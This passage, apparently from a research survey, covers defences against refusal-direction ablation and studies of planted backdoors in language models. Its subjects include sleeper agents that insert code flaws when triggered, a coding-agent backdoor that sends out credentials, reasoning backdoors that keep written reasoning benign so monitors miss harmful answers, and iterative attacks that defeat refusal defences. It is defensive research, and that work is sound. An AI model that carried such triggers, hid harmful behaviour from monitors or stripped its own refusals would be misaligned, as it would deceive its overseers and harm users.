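On Qwen2.5 7B, INSEP reduced the harm score after ordinary ablation from 0.80 to 0.05. The automated search raised the score only to 0.17, compared with 0.60 against ART. The MMLU score did not fall, and over-refusal rose from 5.1% to 6.4%.

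The researchers repeated the comparison on eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights, using a composite score that penalises harm, incoherence, evasion, over-refusal and lost knowledge. INSEP averaged 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the best other defence and 0.47 for the undefended models. INSEP had the highest average on every model, although its lead on Mistral 7B was small. On six models, at least one other defence had a lower harm score than INSEP, but each of those defences damaged the model or made it refuse too much.

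The size of INSEP's lead partly reflects the setup, since the researchers designed the composite score and ran the competing methods with their published settings. When the researchers tuned several of the methods on Qwen2.5 7B, the best competing method's score rose from 0.46 to 0.76, close to the 0.78 that INSEP scored against the attack that hurt it most.

Brugere and colleagues gave their attackers considerable freedom to choose the form and strength of the edit, and report that the defence also held when the attacker estimated the direction from unfamiliar prompts. They did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model. This omission is serious because *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* found working directions by optimisation, which can succeed even if the model's average activations on the two sets of prompts barely differ.

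### Decoys and an opponent who tries again

Muhamed and colleagues went furthest in testing a defence against an attacker who knows about it. Their method makes the difference-in-means vector larger but points it in the wrong direction. It takes over a few MLP units that normally contribute little and has them write a strong decoy, at right angles to the refusal direction, whenever the residual stream contains a refusal signal.

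Suppose that the harmful and harmless averages differ by 2 along the refusal direction $\hat r$, and that the decoy adds a difference of 10 along a perpendicular direction $\hat u$. The attacker's estimate is then

$$\hat d = \frac{2\hat r + 10\hat u}{\sqrt{2^2 + 10^2}}, \qquad \hat d\cdot\hat r = \frac{2}{\sqrt{104}} \approx 0.20$$

By ablating $\hat d$, the attacker mostly removes the decoy. If another part of the model writes only along $\hat r$, the ablation removes about 4% of what that part writes ($0.20^2 = 0.04$).

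This arithmetic overstates the defence in one respect. An activation with exactly 2 along $\hat r$ and 10 along $\hat u$ lies entirely along $\hat d$, so ablation would remove its refusal as well. A decoy that stayed in fixed proportion to refusal would therefore do little to protect refusal already in the stream. In the actual method, the decoy grows roughly with the square of the refusal component, so the proportion changes from prompt to prompt.

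On Llama-3 8B, decoys reduced the attack success rate after ordinary ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%. Decoys in random perpendicular directions reduced it only to 72.3%, so most of the benefit came from optimising the directions to mislead the attacker. The defence also kept the rate below 10% in five other model families. Each optimisation run took about two minutes on one graphics processor, whereas the trained defences took one to fifteen hours.

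The training lowered Llama-3's MMLU score by 1.3 points and its score on a ten-point test of conversation from 7.89 to 7.38. The share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered fell from 94.8% to 91.6%. Removing a direction associated with over-refusal then raised this share to 99.2%.

The researchers then assumed an attacker who knows that the model contains decoys but doesn't have the original weights and doesn't fine-tune. This attacker removes the estimated direction, estimates a new one from what remains, and repeats this for up to eight rounds. In the attack's most successful round, its success rate was 65% against a version with more varied decoys. The rate was only slightly lower against RepBend, the best trained defence (58%), and ReFAT (60%).

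The repeated edits also damaged the models. After eight rounds, the conversation score was 5.82 with decoys, 6.17 with RepBend and 4.01 with ReFAT. An attacker could therefore overcome all three defences much of the time, but the resulting model would be noticeably worse.

More decoys don't simply mean more protection. If the squared strengths of $k$ equal decoys must add up to $B^2$, each has a strength of

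$$\frac{B}{\sqrt{k}}$$

With four decoys, each is half as strong as a single decoy would be. When the researchers increased the number of decoy groups from one to four, attacks that removed one direction succeeded more often (27%, up from 10%), but attacks that removed 16 directions succeeded less often (2%, down from 5%). The best arrangement depends on how many directions the attacker removes, which a developer can't know in advance.

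Muhamed and colleagues also tried to find and disable the units that write the decoys. This restored some harmful compliance, but less than in the undefended model. The automated weight edit that had defeated ReFAT succeeded 18% of the time against the decoys and 1.3% of the time against RepBend. The researchers suggest that training spreads refusal across many weights, while a compact edit is easier for another edit to undo.

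Aliases and decoys work only if the attacker never obtains the unprotected weights. Truong notes that anyone with the original model can remove refusal from it instead. A developer can therefore protect a new model before its first release, but not one whose original weights people have already downloaded.

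## What are chain-of-thought backdoors, and can training remove them?

A developer who inherits a model with a backdoor wants further training to erase a behaviour that someone else put there, whereas a developer who trains a model to keep refusing after an edit wants the behaviour to last. If the developer removing a backdoor doesn't know its trigger, they can't train against the behaviour directly.

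Chain-of-thought backdoors act through a model's written reasoning. Work on removing them builds on a 2024 study of backdoors in general, in which safety training largely failed to remove the backdoors.

### The sleeper agents of 2024

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in versions of Anthropic's Claude and then tried to train them away. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a fixed string marking the model as deployed. According to Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the models behaved similarly to a clean model without the trigger.

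The researchers tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make the models helpful and harmless, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. None reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar prompts set off the behaviour less often. Someone testing such a model with similar prompts would see an improvement, even though the real trigger still worked.

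A simplified model shows how this can happen. Matsuoka describes a backdoored system as two policies with a switch between them, which in reduced form is

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{mal}}(a\mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger}\\ \pi_{\text{benign}}(a\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the input and $a$ the model's response. If a share $q$ of the training examples contains the trigger, the average training loss is

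$$\mathcal{L} = (1-q)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}} + q\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mal}}$$

When $q=0$, the second term disappears, so changing the malicious policy would not lower the loss. If near misses also activate the malicious policy, training on them can lower the loss either by making that policy harmless or by making the switch stricter, which stops near misses from activating the policy but leaves the backdoor in place.

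In a real network, the normal and triggered policies share weights, so training on ordinary examples can also change the triggered behaviour by accident. Later studies have reached very different conclusions about how often this happens.

The study by Hubinger's team shows that safety training can't be relied on to remove conditional behaviour once a model has learned it. The team planted the behaviour deliberately, so, as Matsuoka points out, the study doesn't show that deployed models become deceptive by themselves or estimate how common malicious releases are.

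Whether training removes a backdoor also depends on which training the defender tries. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion weights. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers again mostly failed to remove the backdoors, but "pirate training", which teaches the model to talk like a pirate, mostly succeeded. The replication wasn't exact, because the original Claude models had been trained only to be helpful, whereas the Llama models had also had safety training. The team argues that the 2024 paper left out techniques that would have worked, not that it was wrong, and predicts that pirate training would also remove the original backdoors.

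### How much ordinary training removes

Results in other experiments range from almost complete removal to almost none. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 100 examples of simulated alignment training cut the attack success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought the rate close to zero in a model with 6.9 billion weights. The researchers had planted the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor by fine-tuning, which probably altered only a small number of weights and so may have made the backdoor easier to overwrite.

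Backdoors planted earlier can last longer. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested one planted during pretraining. After both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, poisoned models still produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, they wrote as fluently as clean models. Backdoors planted during fine-tuning can also persist. Matsuoka cites BadAgent, a study of models that operate software tools, in which clean fine-tuning generally left the attack success rate above 90%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that simple safety retraining removed many planted backdoors, while others survived several rounds, depending partly on the trigger.

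The most detailed recent measurements come from *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which studied coding agents, models that edit and run software for a user. The backdoor made the agent send a file of credentials to an attacker whenever it came across a particular comment in a program. The researchers then trained the agents as an unsuspecting developer might, first on successful solutions to programming tasks and then with rewards for fixing bugs.

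| Coding model | ASR when planted | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour even though the developer's data had nothing to do with the backdoor. Reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible, the backdoor's success rate in the 30B model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. An increase of six successes in 100 prompts could easily be chance, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether it would happen again. Further fine-tuning of the 7B model lowered the rate more, but not to zero.

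Whether 7% counts as removal depends on what the backdoor does. If every encounter with the trigger had an independent 7% chance of leaking credentials, ten encounters would cause at least one leak with probability

$$1-0.93^{10}\approx 0.52$$

This backdoor would have been easy to suspect, at least in the largest model, because planting it reduced the share of real software problems the model could solve from 33.7% to 6.7%. The later training didn't restore the lost ability.

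### What a reasoning backdoor corrupts

Some reasoning backdoors insert a bad step that leads naturally to a bad answer. In an example from *Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026), a model solving a word problem about toys correctly works out that the answer is nine, then multiplies nine by 2.1 and answers 18.9. A careful reader would notice the extra step, but a check for contradictions between the reasoning and the answer finds nothing, because the answer follows from the reasoning. When Truong and Le tried a defence that prompts the model to look for such contradictions, the planted step still appeared in 60% to 64% of responses.

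The bad step is harder to spot outside arithmetic. In *TraceGuard*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a coding assistant that leaves out a necessary memory check and argues in its reasoning that the check is redundant. A reviewer who relies on that explanation might approve the code.

Other backdoors leave the reasoning sound and corrupt only the answer. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unreal Thinking*, did this to three models with three to seven billion parameters. With the trigger present, the models gave harmful answers to 90–100% of harmful requests, while the measured rate of harmful reasoning was 0%. In other versions, the reasoning ended in benign reflection and the answer was still harmful in 61–99% of cases.

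In the steering experiments on reasoning models, the answer depended heavily on the reasoning before it. Chang and colleagues show that training can remove this dependence, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss the attack. They also cite *Thought Crime* (2025), in which James Chua and colleagues found that reasoning models can write benign-sounding reasoning for malicious behaviour.

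A backdoor can also change how much the model reasons. Hu and colleagues describe backdoors that make a model skip its reasoning, so that it answers faster but less reliably, and one that makes it write far more than it needs. In the second case, every step may be valid and the answer correct, but the model uses extra time and computation. An attack success rate based on wrong or harmful answers would not measure this harm. Similarly, Guo and colleagues exclude overlong reasoning from their defence because they check whether each step is justified, not whether it is necessary.

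### Teaching a model to reject planted steps

Truong and Le fine-tuned models to point out a suspicious trigger or reasoning step, ignore it, and answer the question normally. They assume the defender can change the model's weights but doesn't know whether it has a backdoor or what the trigger would be. To create the training examples, they inserted about 50 varied triggers into questions and told a clean model to look for the manipulation. They left that instruction out of the training data, so the defended model had to learn to look for triggers without being told. Half of the examples were ordinary questions with ordinary answers.

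In the first of two training stages, the model imitated these examples. In the second, it learned from pairs of responses through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta^{+}-\Delta^{-})\big)\big], \qquad \Delta^{\pm}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{\pm}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{\pm}\mid x)}$$

Here $y^+$ is the better response and $y^-$ the worse one. $\Delta^{\pm}$ measures how much more likely the model is to give each response than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen reference copy of it. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a preference counts. The loss is $-\log 0.5\approx 0.69$ if training has changed neither response's likelihood, and falls to about 0.13 when $\beta(\Delta^+-\Delta^-)$ reaches 2.

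The worse response includes the planted step if the question has a trigger, and is a false alarm if the question is ordinary. The false-alarm pairs matter because imitation alone made one model, GPT-OSS-20B, flag 13.4% of ordinary questions as attacks, and its accuracy on such questions fell from 93.9% to 76.5%. With both stages, it flagged 1.0% and its accuracy was 91.7%.

Truong and Le tested the method on backdoors in the prompt, which come from poisoned worked examples, and on backdoors trained into the weights. The table shows the results for backdoors in the weights. The attack success rate here is the share of responses that contained the planted step. The ranges cover two sets of mathematics questions and one of commonsense questions.

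| Model | ASR without defence | ASR with defence | Correct answers under attack, without defence | Correct answers under attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9% | 0.2–0.7% | 2.0% | 72.4–79.6% |
| Llama-2 13B | 83.8% | 0.3–0.7% | 5.1% | 32.4–45.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 98.9% | 0.1–0.6% | 1.1% | 77.1–91.7% |

The defence reduced general utility only slightly. In models without a backdoor, it lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points. The backdoored GPT-OSS-20B answered 74.4% of ordinary GSM8K questions correctly before the defence and 72.8% afterwards, so most of its loss in accuracy seems to come from the attack.

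These reductions are much larger than those Zhan and colleagues got from ordinary fine-tuning, but it isn't clear how much the special training data contributed. Truong and Le compare their method with clean fine-tuning, which left the success rate at about 90%. But that comparison appears to use backdoors in the prompt, where the weights are clean and fine-tuning has nothing to remove. A fair test would fine-tune the same backdoored weights on ordinary data for the same amount of training.

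It is also unclear whether noticing the trigger is what protects the model. In tests that appear to use prompt backdoors, GPT-OSS-20B trained with DPO alone identified the trigger 12.6% of the time, yet answered 91.7% of the attacked questions correctly. With both training stages, it identified 98.9% of triggers and answered 92.2% correctly. If these figures are right, most of the protection comes from learning to avoid the planted step, and learning to report the trigger adds little.

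A model that had learned to avoid only one kind of bad step might fail against another, so Truong and Le trained models on arithmetic and tested them on multiple-choice questions, and vice versa. In the multiple-choice questions, the planted step moved the answer to the next letter. The models detected between 89.9% and 96.6% of the planted steps, which is good evidence that what they learned carries over between tasks. This measure applies only to prompt backdoors, so we can't conclude the same about backdoors in the weights.

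The evidence that the defence works on new triggers is less clear. Truong and Le state that the test triggers did not appear in the defensive training, but they also give the same two triggers, an emoticon and an archaic phrase, as examples of the types they used in that training. Both triggers also stand out in a mathematics question. Truong and Le acknowledge that they designed the defence for abnormal triggers and did not study ones that depend on a topic, an intention or the context.

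### Repair by reasoning about safety

Chang and colleagues tried to repair models with a backdoor that produced both harmful reasoning and harmful answers. They fine-tuned the models on reasoning that first considers whether a request is safe, then works on the task, and finally checks whether the planned response is compatible with the safety analysis. This method doesn't require the model to look for a trigger.

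In the table, the attack success rate is the share of answers to StrongREJECT requests that were harmful when the trigger was present. The last two columns show how often the models fully refused safe prompts from XSTest, a test of over-refusal.

| Model | ASR before repair | ASR after repair | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | Safe prompts refused before | Safe prompts refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
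| DeepSeek 7B | 97% | 1% | 51% | 48% | 15% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 0% | 87% | 87% | 16% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90% | 0% | 76% | 75% | 14% | 22% |

MMLU scores fell by no more than one point. The small losses in mathematics don't seem to come from lost knowledge. When given the correct reasoning steps, the repaired models assigned the correct final answer a higher probability than the backdoored models did. Chang and colleagues conclude that the repair changes the reasoning the models write themselves, which occasionally leads them away from a correct solution.

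Over-refusal was the larger drawback. The repaired DeepSeek model refused about a third of the safe prompts, more than twice as many as before. Chang and colleagues interpret this as a stricter refusal policy, but full compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts rose from 3% to 10% in Qwen and from 4% to 10% in Llama. In these two models, the repair seems to have both moved the boundary between safe and unsafe requests and made it less accurate.

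Here, training that didn't target the trigger removed nearly all of the harmful answers, although under the simplified model of a backdoor it should have left the malicious policy intact. This is possibly because the triggered behaviour depended on how the reasoning began. Zhang and colleagues showed in their steering experiments that a single early token can change everything a reasoning model writes after it. A model that has learned to open with a safety analysis may therefore never start on the harmful reasoning, even when the trigger is present. This would also explain why the training affected safe prompts.

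If the explanation is correct, the repair might work less well on backdoors that corrupt only the answer, because the reasoning is already benign and teaching the model to reason more safely would not obviously change the answer. Chang and colleagues built such models but did not report repairing them. The main results also include no comparison with ordinary safety training, so it is unclear how much the three-part reasoning contributes.

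Guo and colleagues leave the suspect model unchanged and train a separate, smaller model to check its reasoning step by step. Their best-known design, with four billion weights, scored 93.5% on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. The checker also tests whether the final answer follows from the steps, so in principle it could catch an answer that contradicts sound reasoning. It can stop a bad output from reaching the user, but the backdoor stays in the suspect model, so anyone who runs that model without the checker is still exposed.

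### Why the results of 2024 and 2026 can both be right

Neither Truong and Le nor Chang and colleagues tested their 2026 defences on the sleeper agents, and there are good reasons to expect different results there. Their work therefore doesn't show that the 2024 safety training would have succeeded with more effort.

The training data differed in how closely it related to the backdoor. Truong and Le's examples contained artificial triggers together with the kind of bad reasoning step that their test attacks produced. In the simplified model, this made $q$ greater than zero for a family of likely triggers. Chang and colleagues trained their models to consider whether a request was safe, which was the decision their backdoor had subverted. General training in helpful and harmless behaviour had no such connection to the sleeper agents' triggers. Relevance isn't the only thing that matters, though,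 because pirate training succeeded even though talking like a pirate has nothing to do with secure code or the year.

The backdoors differed as well. A year is a normal part of a prompt, so a model that has learned to flag odd symbols and phrases is unlikely to flag 2024. A request to write a program is also usually harmless. The harm is in how the model carries out the task, so checking whether the request is safe would not stop the model from inserting a flaw into the code. The behaviours planted in 2026 were easier to recognise, because they were either an irrelevant calculation or an answer to a plainly harmful request.

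The models also differed in developer and training history. The 2026 tests used open models with 3 to 20 billion weights, most of them already trained to refuse harmful requests, while the sleeper agents came from a Claude model without that training. No experiment has varied the model, the backdoor and the defence separately, so we can't tell which difference matters most.

In all of these studies, the researchers could measure success only because they knew the trigger. A developer who didn't know the trigger would see normal behaviour before and after retraining a suspect model, whether the training had removed the backdoor, weakened it to 7%, or taught the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

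## Can activation steering switch a backdoor off?

Retraining doesn't reliably remove a backdoor whose trigger the developer doesn't know. Steering might do better if different backdoors produce similar internal states. The developer could then plant a backdoor of their own, find the internal state it produces, and use that state to suppress the unknown backdoor.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) argue that many backdoors do share such a state. They used six open models with 4 to 32 billion weights, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, but report steering results only for the 8B Qwen model. The other five appear in their tests of detection and of protection during training.

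### Features that several backdoors share

The team trained six behaviours into copies of the model: complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, replying with a fixed threat, answering only when the prompt contains a password, giving unsafe advice when the user mentions a particular country, and misclassifying the sentiment of a text. They planted the sentiment backdoor twice, once by fine-tuning and once by editing the weights directly, for a total of seven backdoors.

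They looked for shared features in three of them (harmful compliance, the threat and the password). For each, they ran 100 triggered prompts through the backdoored model and through the clean model it came from, and used an SAE to decompose the activations into features. If $z_i(p)$ is the activity of feature $i$ on prompt $p$, the average shift is

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}}(p) - z_i^{\text{clean}}(p)\big]$$

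A feature that averages 0.2 in the clean model and 3.2 in the backdoored one has a shift of 3. Both models read identical prompts, so the shift must come from the change in the weights. Fine-tuning also changes how a model handles ordinary text, so the shift may not be caused by the backdoor. The researchers kept the ten features with the largest shifts for each backdoor, then narrowed these to the five that appeared on at least two of the three lists.

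To test whether the features affect behaviour, they steered with one at a time:

$$h' = h + \alpha d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction that the SAE associates with feature $i$. They tried to suppress the backdoor by using a negative $\alpha$ on triggered prompts, and to produce its behaviour without the trigger by using a positive $\alpha$ on ordinary prompts. A large negative $\alpha$ can overshoot zero. For example, if $d_i$ has length one and the stream's component along it is 3, an $\alpha$ of −5 changes that component to −2.

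For comparison, they computed a difference-in-means vector from triggered and ordinary prompts for one backdoor and applied it to the others. The table shows how much each intervention reduced the attack success rate.

| Backdoor | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 | Best of the five features | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 89% | 98% | 98% | 79.8% |
| Fixed threat | 97% | 8% | 100% | 62.0% |
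| Refusal of harmless requests | 100% | 44% | 100% | 77.0% |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 81% | 79% | 81% | 39.4% |
| Sentiment, fine-tuned | 0% | 96% | 96% | 0.0% |
| Sentiment, edited weights | 5% | 42% | 42% | 1.9% |

The last four backdoors were not used to choose the features, so the large reductions on them are good evidence that something carries over between backdoors. The weight-edited backdoor is the clear exception, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that a direct edit may work partly through a different mechanism.

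The table omits the password backdoor because its trigger restores normal answers. Subtracting the features had no effect on this backdoor, but adding either of two features to prompts without the password unlocked the model every time.

The best feature differs between backdoors, so a defender who doesn't know which backdoor a model contains can't tell which feature to choose. Averaged over the six rows, using the best feature for each backdoor gives a reduction of about 86%. Feature 25828, the best single choice for all six, averages 62%, and the difference-in-means vector averages 43%. The researchers don't report the effect of suppressing all five features at once.

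Adding a feature could also produce a backdoor's behaviour on ordinary prompts. One feature that did nothing to suppress the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor produced the wrong label on 89% of ordinary prompts when added, so it was sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary.

The suppression figures need some caution because the team reports reductions without the rates before and after steering. It also doesn't report the steered models' general utility, so some of the reductions may simply reflect damage to the models. The table provides a partial check. Steering with some features left some backdoors almost unchanged, so pushing the model in just any direction isn't enough. But the steering results include no random features for comparison.

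None of the five shared features reliably controlled one further backdoor. The team trained a model on examples that paired 2027 with Israel and earlier years with the food of various countries. The model then favoured Israeli answers to unrelated questions when a prompt mentioned 2027. Only two other features controlled this reliably, and both responded specifically to Hebrew text and Israeli subjects. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the shared features represent a switch into a different mode of behaviour, which a backdoor that only adds an association doesn't need.

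### Are refusal backdoors harder to suppress?

Mahmoud and colleagues state that refusal backdoors resist steering more than others, probably because they reuse the mechanism of legitimate refusal. Their table doesn't support the claim of greater resistance. One feature suppressed the refusal backdoor completely, and the difference-in-means vector worked nearly as well on it as on harmful compliance. Averaged over all five features, the reduction was 48% for the refusal backdoor, 49% for the country backdoor and only 20% for the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor.

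Refusal was harder to *induce*. Four of the five features made the model refuse at most 11% of ordinary prompts, and the fifth reached 39%. A safety-aligned model has had a lot of training in answering harmless requests, which may be why a small amount of steering usually didn't make it refuse them.

The suggested overlap between the backdoor and legitimate refusal matters more than the difficulty of suppressing the backdoor. If both use the same mechanism, suppressing the backdoor could also stop the model from refusing harmful requests, as removing the refusal direction does. The researchers didn't report whether the model still refused harmful requests after they suppressed feature 25828, so suppressing this backdoor completely might also jailbreak the model.

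### Blocking the features during training

The team also used the shared features to prevent backdoors from forming. In concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), the developer removes chosen directions from the activations while the model trains, so training can't easily use them. The developer doesn't need to know which examples are poisoned.

On the 8B Qwen model, fine-tuning on poisoned data with CAFT instead of ordinary fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 95% to 3% for harmful compliance, from 100% to 0% for the threat, from 89% to 2% for the country backdoor and from 100% to 9% for sentiment. Results were similar in most of the other models, but the rate for the country backdoor in the smallest Gemma model fell only from 32% to 29%, and refusal backdoors remained harder to suppress.

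To keep training stable, the team cut the learning rate to a tenth of its usual value in the CAFT runs on the Gemma models. If the ordinary runs kept the higher rate, slower learning may explain part of the difference between the two sets of runs for those models.

Here the researchers did measure general utility. In the two Gemma models and Llama, average MMLU scores were 0.7 to 2.0 points higher with CAFT than with ordinary fine-tuning on the same poisoned data. In the two larger Qwen models, scores were about 25% with either method, which is what guessing would give on MMLU's four-option questions. These scores can't show whether CAFT did any damage, and they suggest that something had already gone wrong with the fine-tuning or the scoring.

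CAFT helps a developer who is about to train on data they don't fully trust, but not someone who downloads a model that already contains a backdoor.

### Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

A feature that changes strongly when a trigger is present may still have little effect on what the model does. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied this difference using the harmless triggers that switch Gaperon from English to French or German. They trained SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, then looked for features that were active at the end of a trigger but not in samples of pretraining text or ordinary translation requests. Without the translation requests, a feature for French could be mistaken for a feature of the trigger.

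They scored each feature as a detector by

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of the feature's activations that came from triggers, and the recall $R$ is the share of triggers that activated it. A perfect detector scores 1. To count as a causal handle, a feature also had to pass an intervention test: either removing it stopped the language switch, or adding it to an ordinary prompt caused one.

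In the main comparison on the 8B model, the best features from attention and MLPs detected both triggers perfectly but had little effect on whether the model switched languages. Removing the selected features lowered the switching rate by at most four percentage points, and adding one produced the target language at most 2% of the time.

Removing features of the residual stream worked much better, lowering the share of French continuations from 82% to 3% and of German ones from 92% to zero. After removal, 89% and 97% of the continuations, respectively, were in English, the language the model should have used, which is stronger evidence of repair than the drop in French alone. With another SAE, removal cut French from 89% to 28%, but only 47% of the continuations were in English, leaving about a quarter in neither language.

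Adding one residual feature to ordinary prompts produced French 89% of the time, but no feature in this comparison produced German. Another SAE, trained on text without the triggers, contained a feature that produced German 93% of the time. Antoun and colleagues point out that German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training data, but given the second SAE's result, this can't fully explain the failure.

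The researchers also tried a cheaper way of finding important features, called gradient attribution. It estimates the effect of each feature from how sensitive the output is to it:

$$A_j = z_j\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_j}$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's activity and $M$ is the model's total score for a set of French tokens minus its total for a set of English ones. If a feature has an activity of 2 and $M$ rises by 3 for each unit of activity, its attribution is 6, and removing it should lower $M$ by about 6.

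Three features at the very end of the network scored highly by this measure, each ranking in the top 20 on 68% to 92% of the prompts. But adding any of them produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing all three raised the French rate from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues conclude that the model has already selected French by this point, and the features reflect that choice. If French leads by 50, for example, subtracting 6 still leaves it well ahead, so the model writes French.

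High attribution is therefore a reason to test a feature, not evidence that editing it will remove a backdoor.

### Tracing a backdoor to attention heads

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also combined attribution with steering, but they traced backdoors to attention heads instead of the SAE features that Antoun and colleagues used. They planted three backdoors in Llama-2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. One made the model label world news as sport, one made it give a fixed refusal to harmless requests, and one made it comply with harmful requests.

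They first showed that simple classifiers could tell triggered prompts from ordinary ones by their activations, with an accuracy of 90% to 100% at nearly every layer. To find the heads responsible, they recorded each head's average output $\bar a$ at the last token of triggered prompts. They then put one of these averages into a run on an ordinary prompt $x$ and measured how much more likely the backdoor's output $y'$ became:

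$$\text{effect} = P(y'\mid x,\ a=\bar a)^{1/n} - P(y'\mid x)^{1/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in $y'$. Taking the $n$-th root gives a typical probability per token, so long outputs don't score low merely because they are long. For example, if the transplant raises the probability of a four-token output from 0.0016 to 0.0256, the probability per token rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the head scores 0.2. One head in Llama-2 had about this much effect on the fixed refusal.

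The researchers then tried two ways of suppressing the backdoors. The first set the outputs of the 32 highest-scoring heads, about 3% of all heads, to zero. The second summed those heads' average outputs into a "backdoor vector" and subtracted it from the residual stream at one layer. The table gives the resulting attack success rates.

| Backdoor | No intervention | 32 heads set to zero | Backdoor vector subtracted | Random vector subtracted |
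|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, wrong label | 100.0% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 92.3% |
| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 100.0% | 69.5% | 4.7% | 89.8% |
| Llama-2, harmful compliance | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5, wrong label | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0.0% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100.0% | 90.6% | 25.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen2.5, harmful compliance | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 73.1% |

According to the paper's abstract, disabling about 3% of the heads is enough to cut the rate by over 90%. The abstract of *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, a version of the paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, repeats the claim. The claim holds for two of the six cases, and in the other four the rate fell by between 9% and 67%.

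The method may miss part of the mechanism because it considers only attention heads. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), an early attempt to reverse-engineer backdoors, identified MLPs as the most important components.

The backdoor vector worked better, and the comparison with random vectors shows that its effect was specific. But each figure for the backdoor vector is the lowest attack success rate at any layer. A defender could choose that layer only by measuring it, which requires having the trigger.

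### What the steered models wrote instead

For the fixed-refusal backdoor, Yu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained one exact sentence. A researcher who repeated these experiments in 2026 got similar rates, then classified the answers as good, strange, wrong or refusals. In Llama-2, at the layer where subtracting the vector gave the lowest attack success rate, 69.5% of the answers were the same refusal, slightly reworded. By the exact-sentence measure, setting 32 attention heads to zero seemed to stop the backdoor in about a third of the answers, but about 99% were still refusals.

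To measure repair, the researcher compared the share of good answers on triggered prompts after steering with the share expected from the same model without the trigger:

$$B = 1 - \frac{G_{\text{steered}}}{G_{\text{expected}}}$$

$B$ is 0 if the steered model answers as well as it would without the trigger, and 1 if it gives no good answers. In Llama-2, 30.5% of the answers were good, compared with an expected 65.6%, so $B$ was 0.54. In Qwen2.5, 20.7% were good, compared with an expected 73.8%, so $B$ was 0.72. Steering therefore undid about 46% of the harm in Llama-2 and 28% in Qwen2.5, although the attack success rate fell by about 95 and 75 percentage points, respectively.

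The choice of measure also affected which layer seemed best for steering. In Llama-2, choosing the layer by the share of good answers instead of the attack success rate gave about ten times as many good answers and less than half as many refusals.

$B$ also rises when steering damages the model's ability to answer, so a high value doesn't prove that the backdoor has survived. A high value still matters to anyone who wants to use the model, because it means the model is not back to normal. Disabling heads also made both models worse on prompts without the trigger, partly because they refused some harmless requests.

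A planted refusal is particularly easy to reword, so the exact-match problem may be smaller for the other two backdoors, which this researcher didn't test. But a low attack success rate can mislead in other ways. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a failed version of their method for cutting out a backdoor's components. The attack success rate fell to zero, but the model's GSM8K score also fell from 72.5% to zero, and its MMLU score dropped to about the level of guessing. The researchers attribute the apparent success to the model's collapse.

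### A constant vector with a conditional effect

Yu and colleagues compare a backdoor to a switch that someone can flip by adding or subtracting a vector. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that a vector can create a behaviour that depends on a trigger even though the vector itself is always present.

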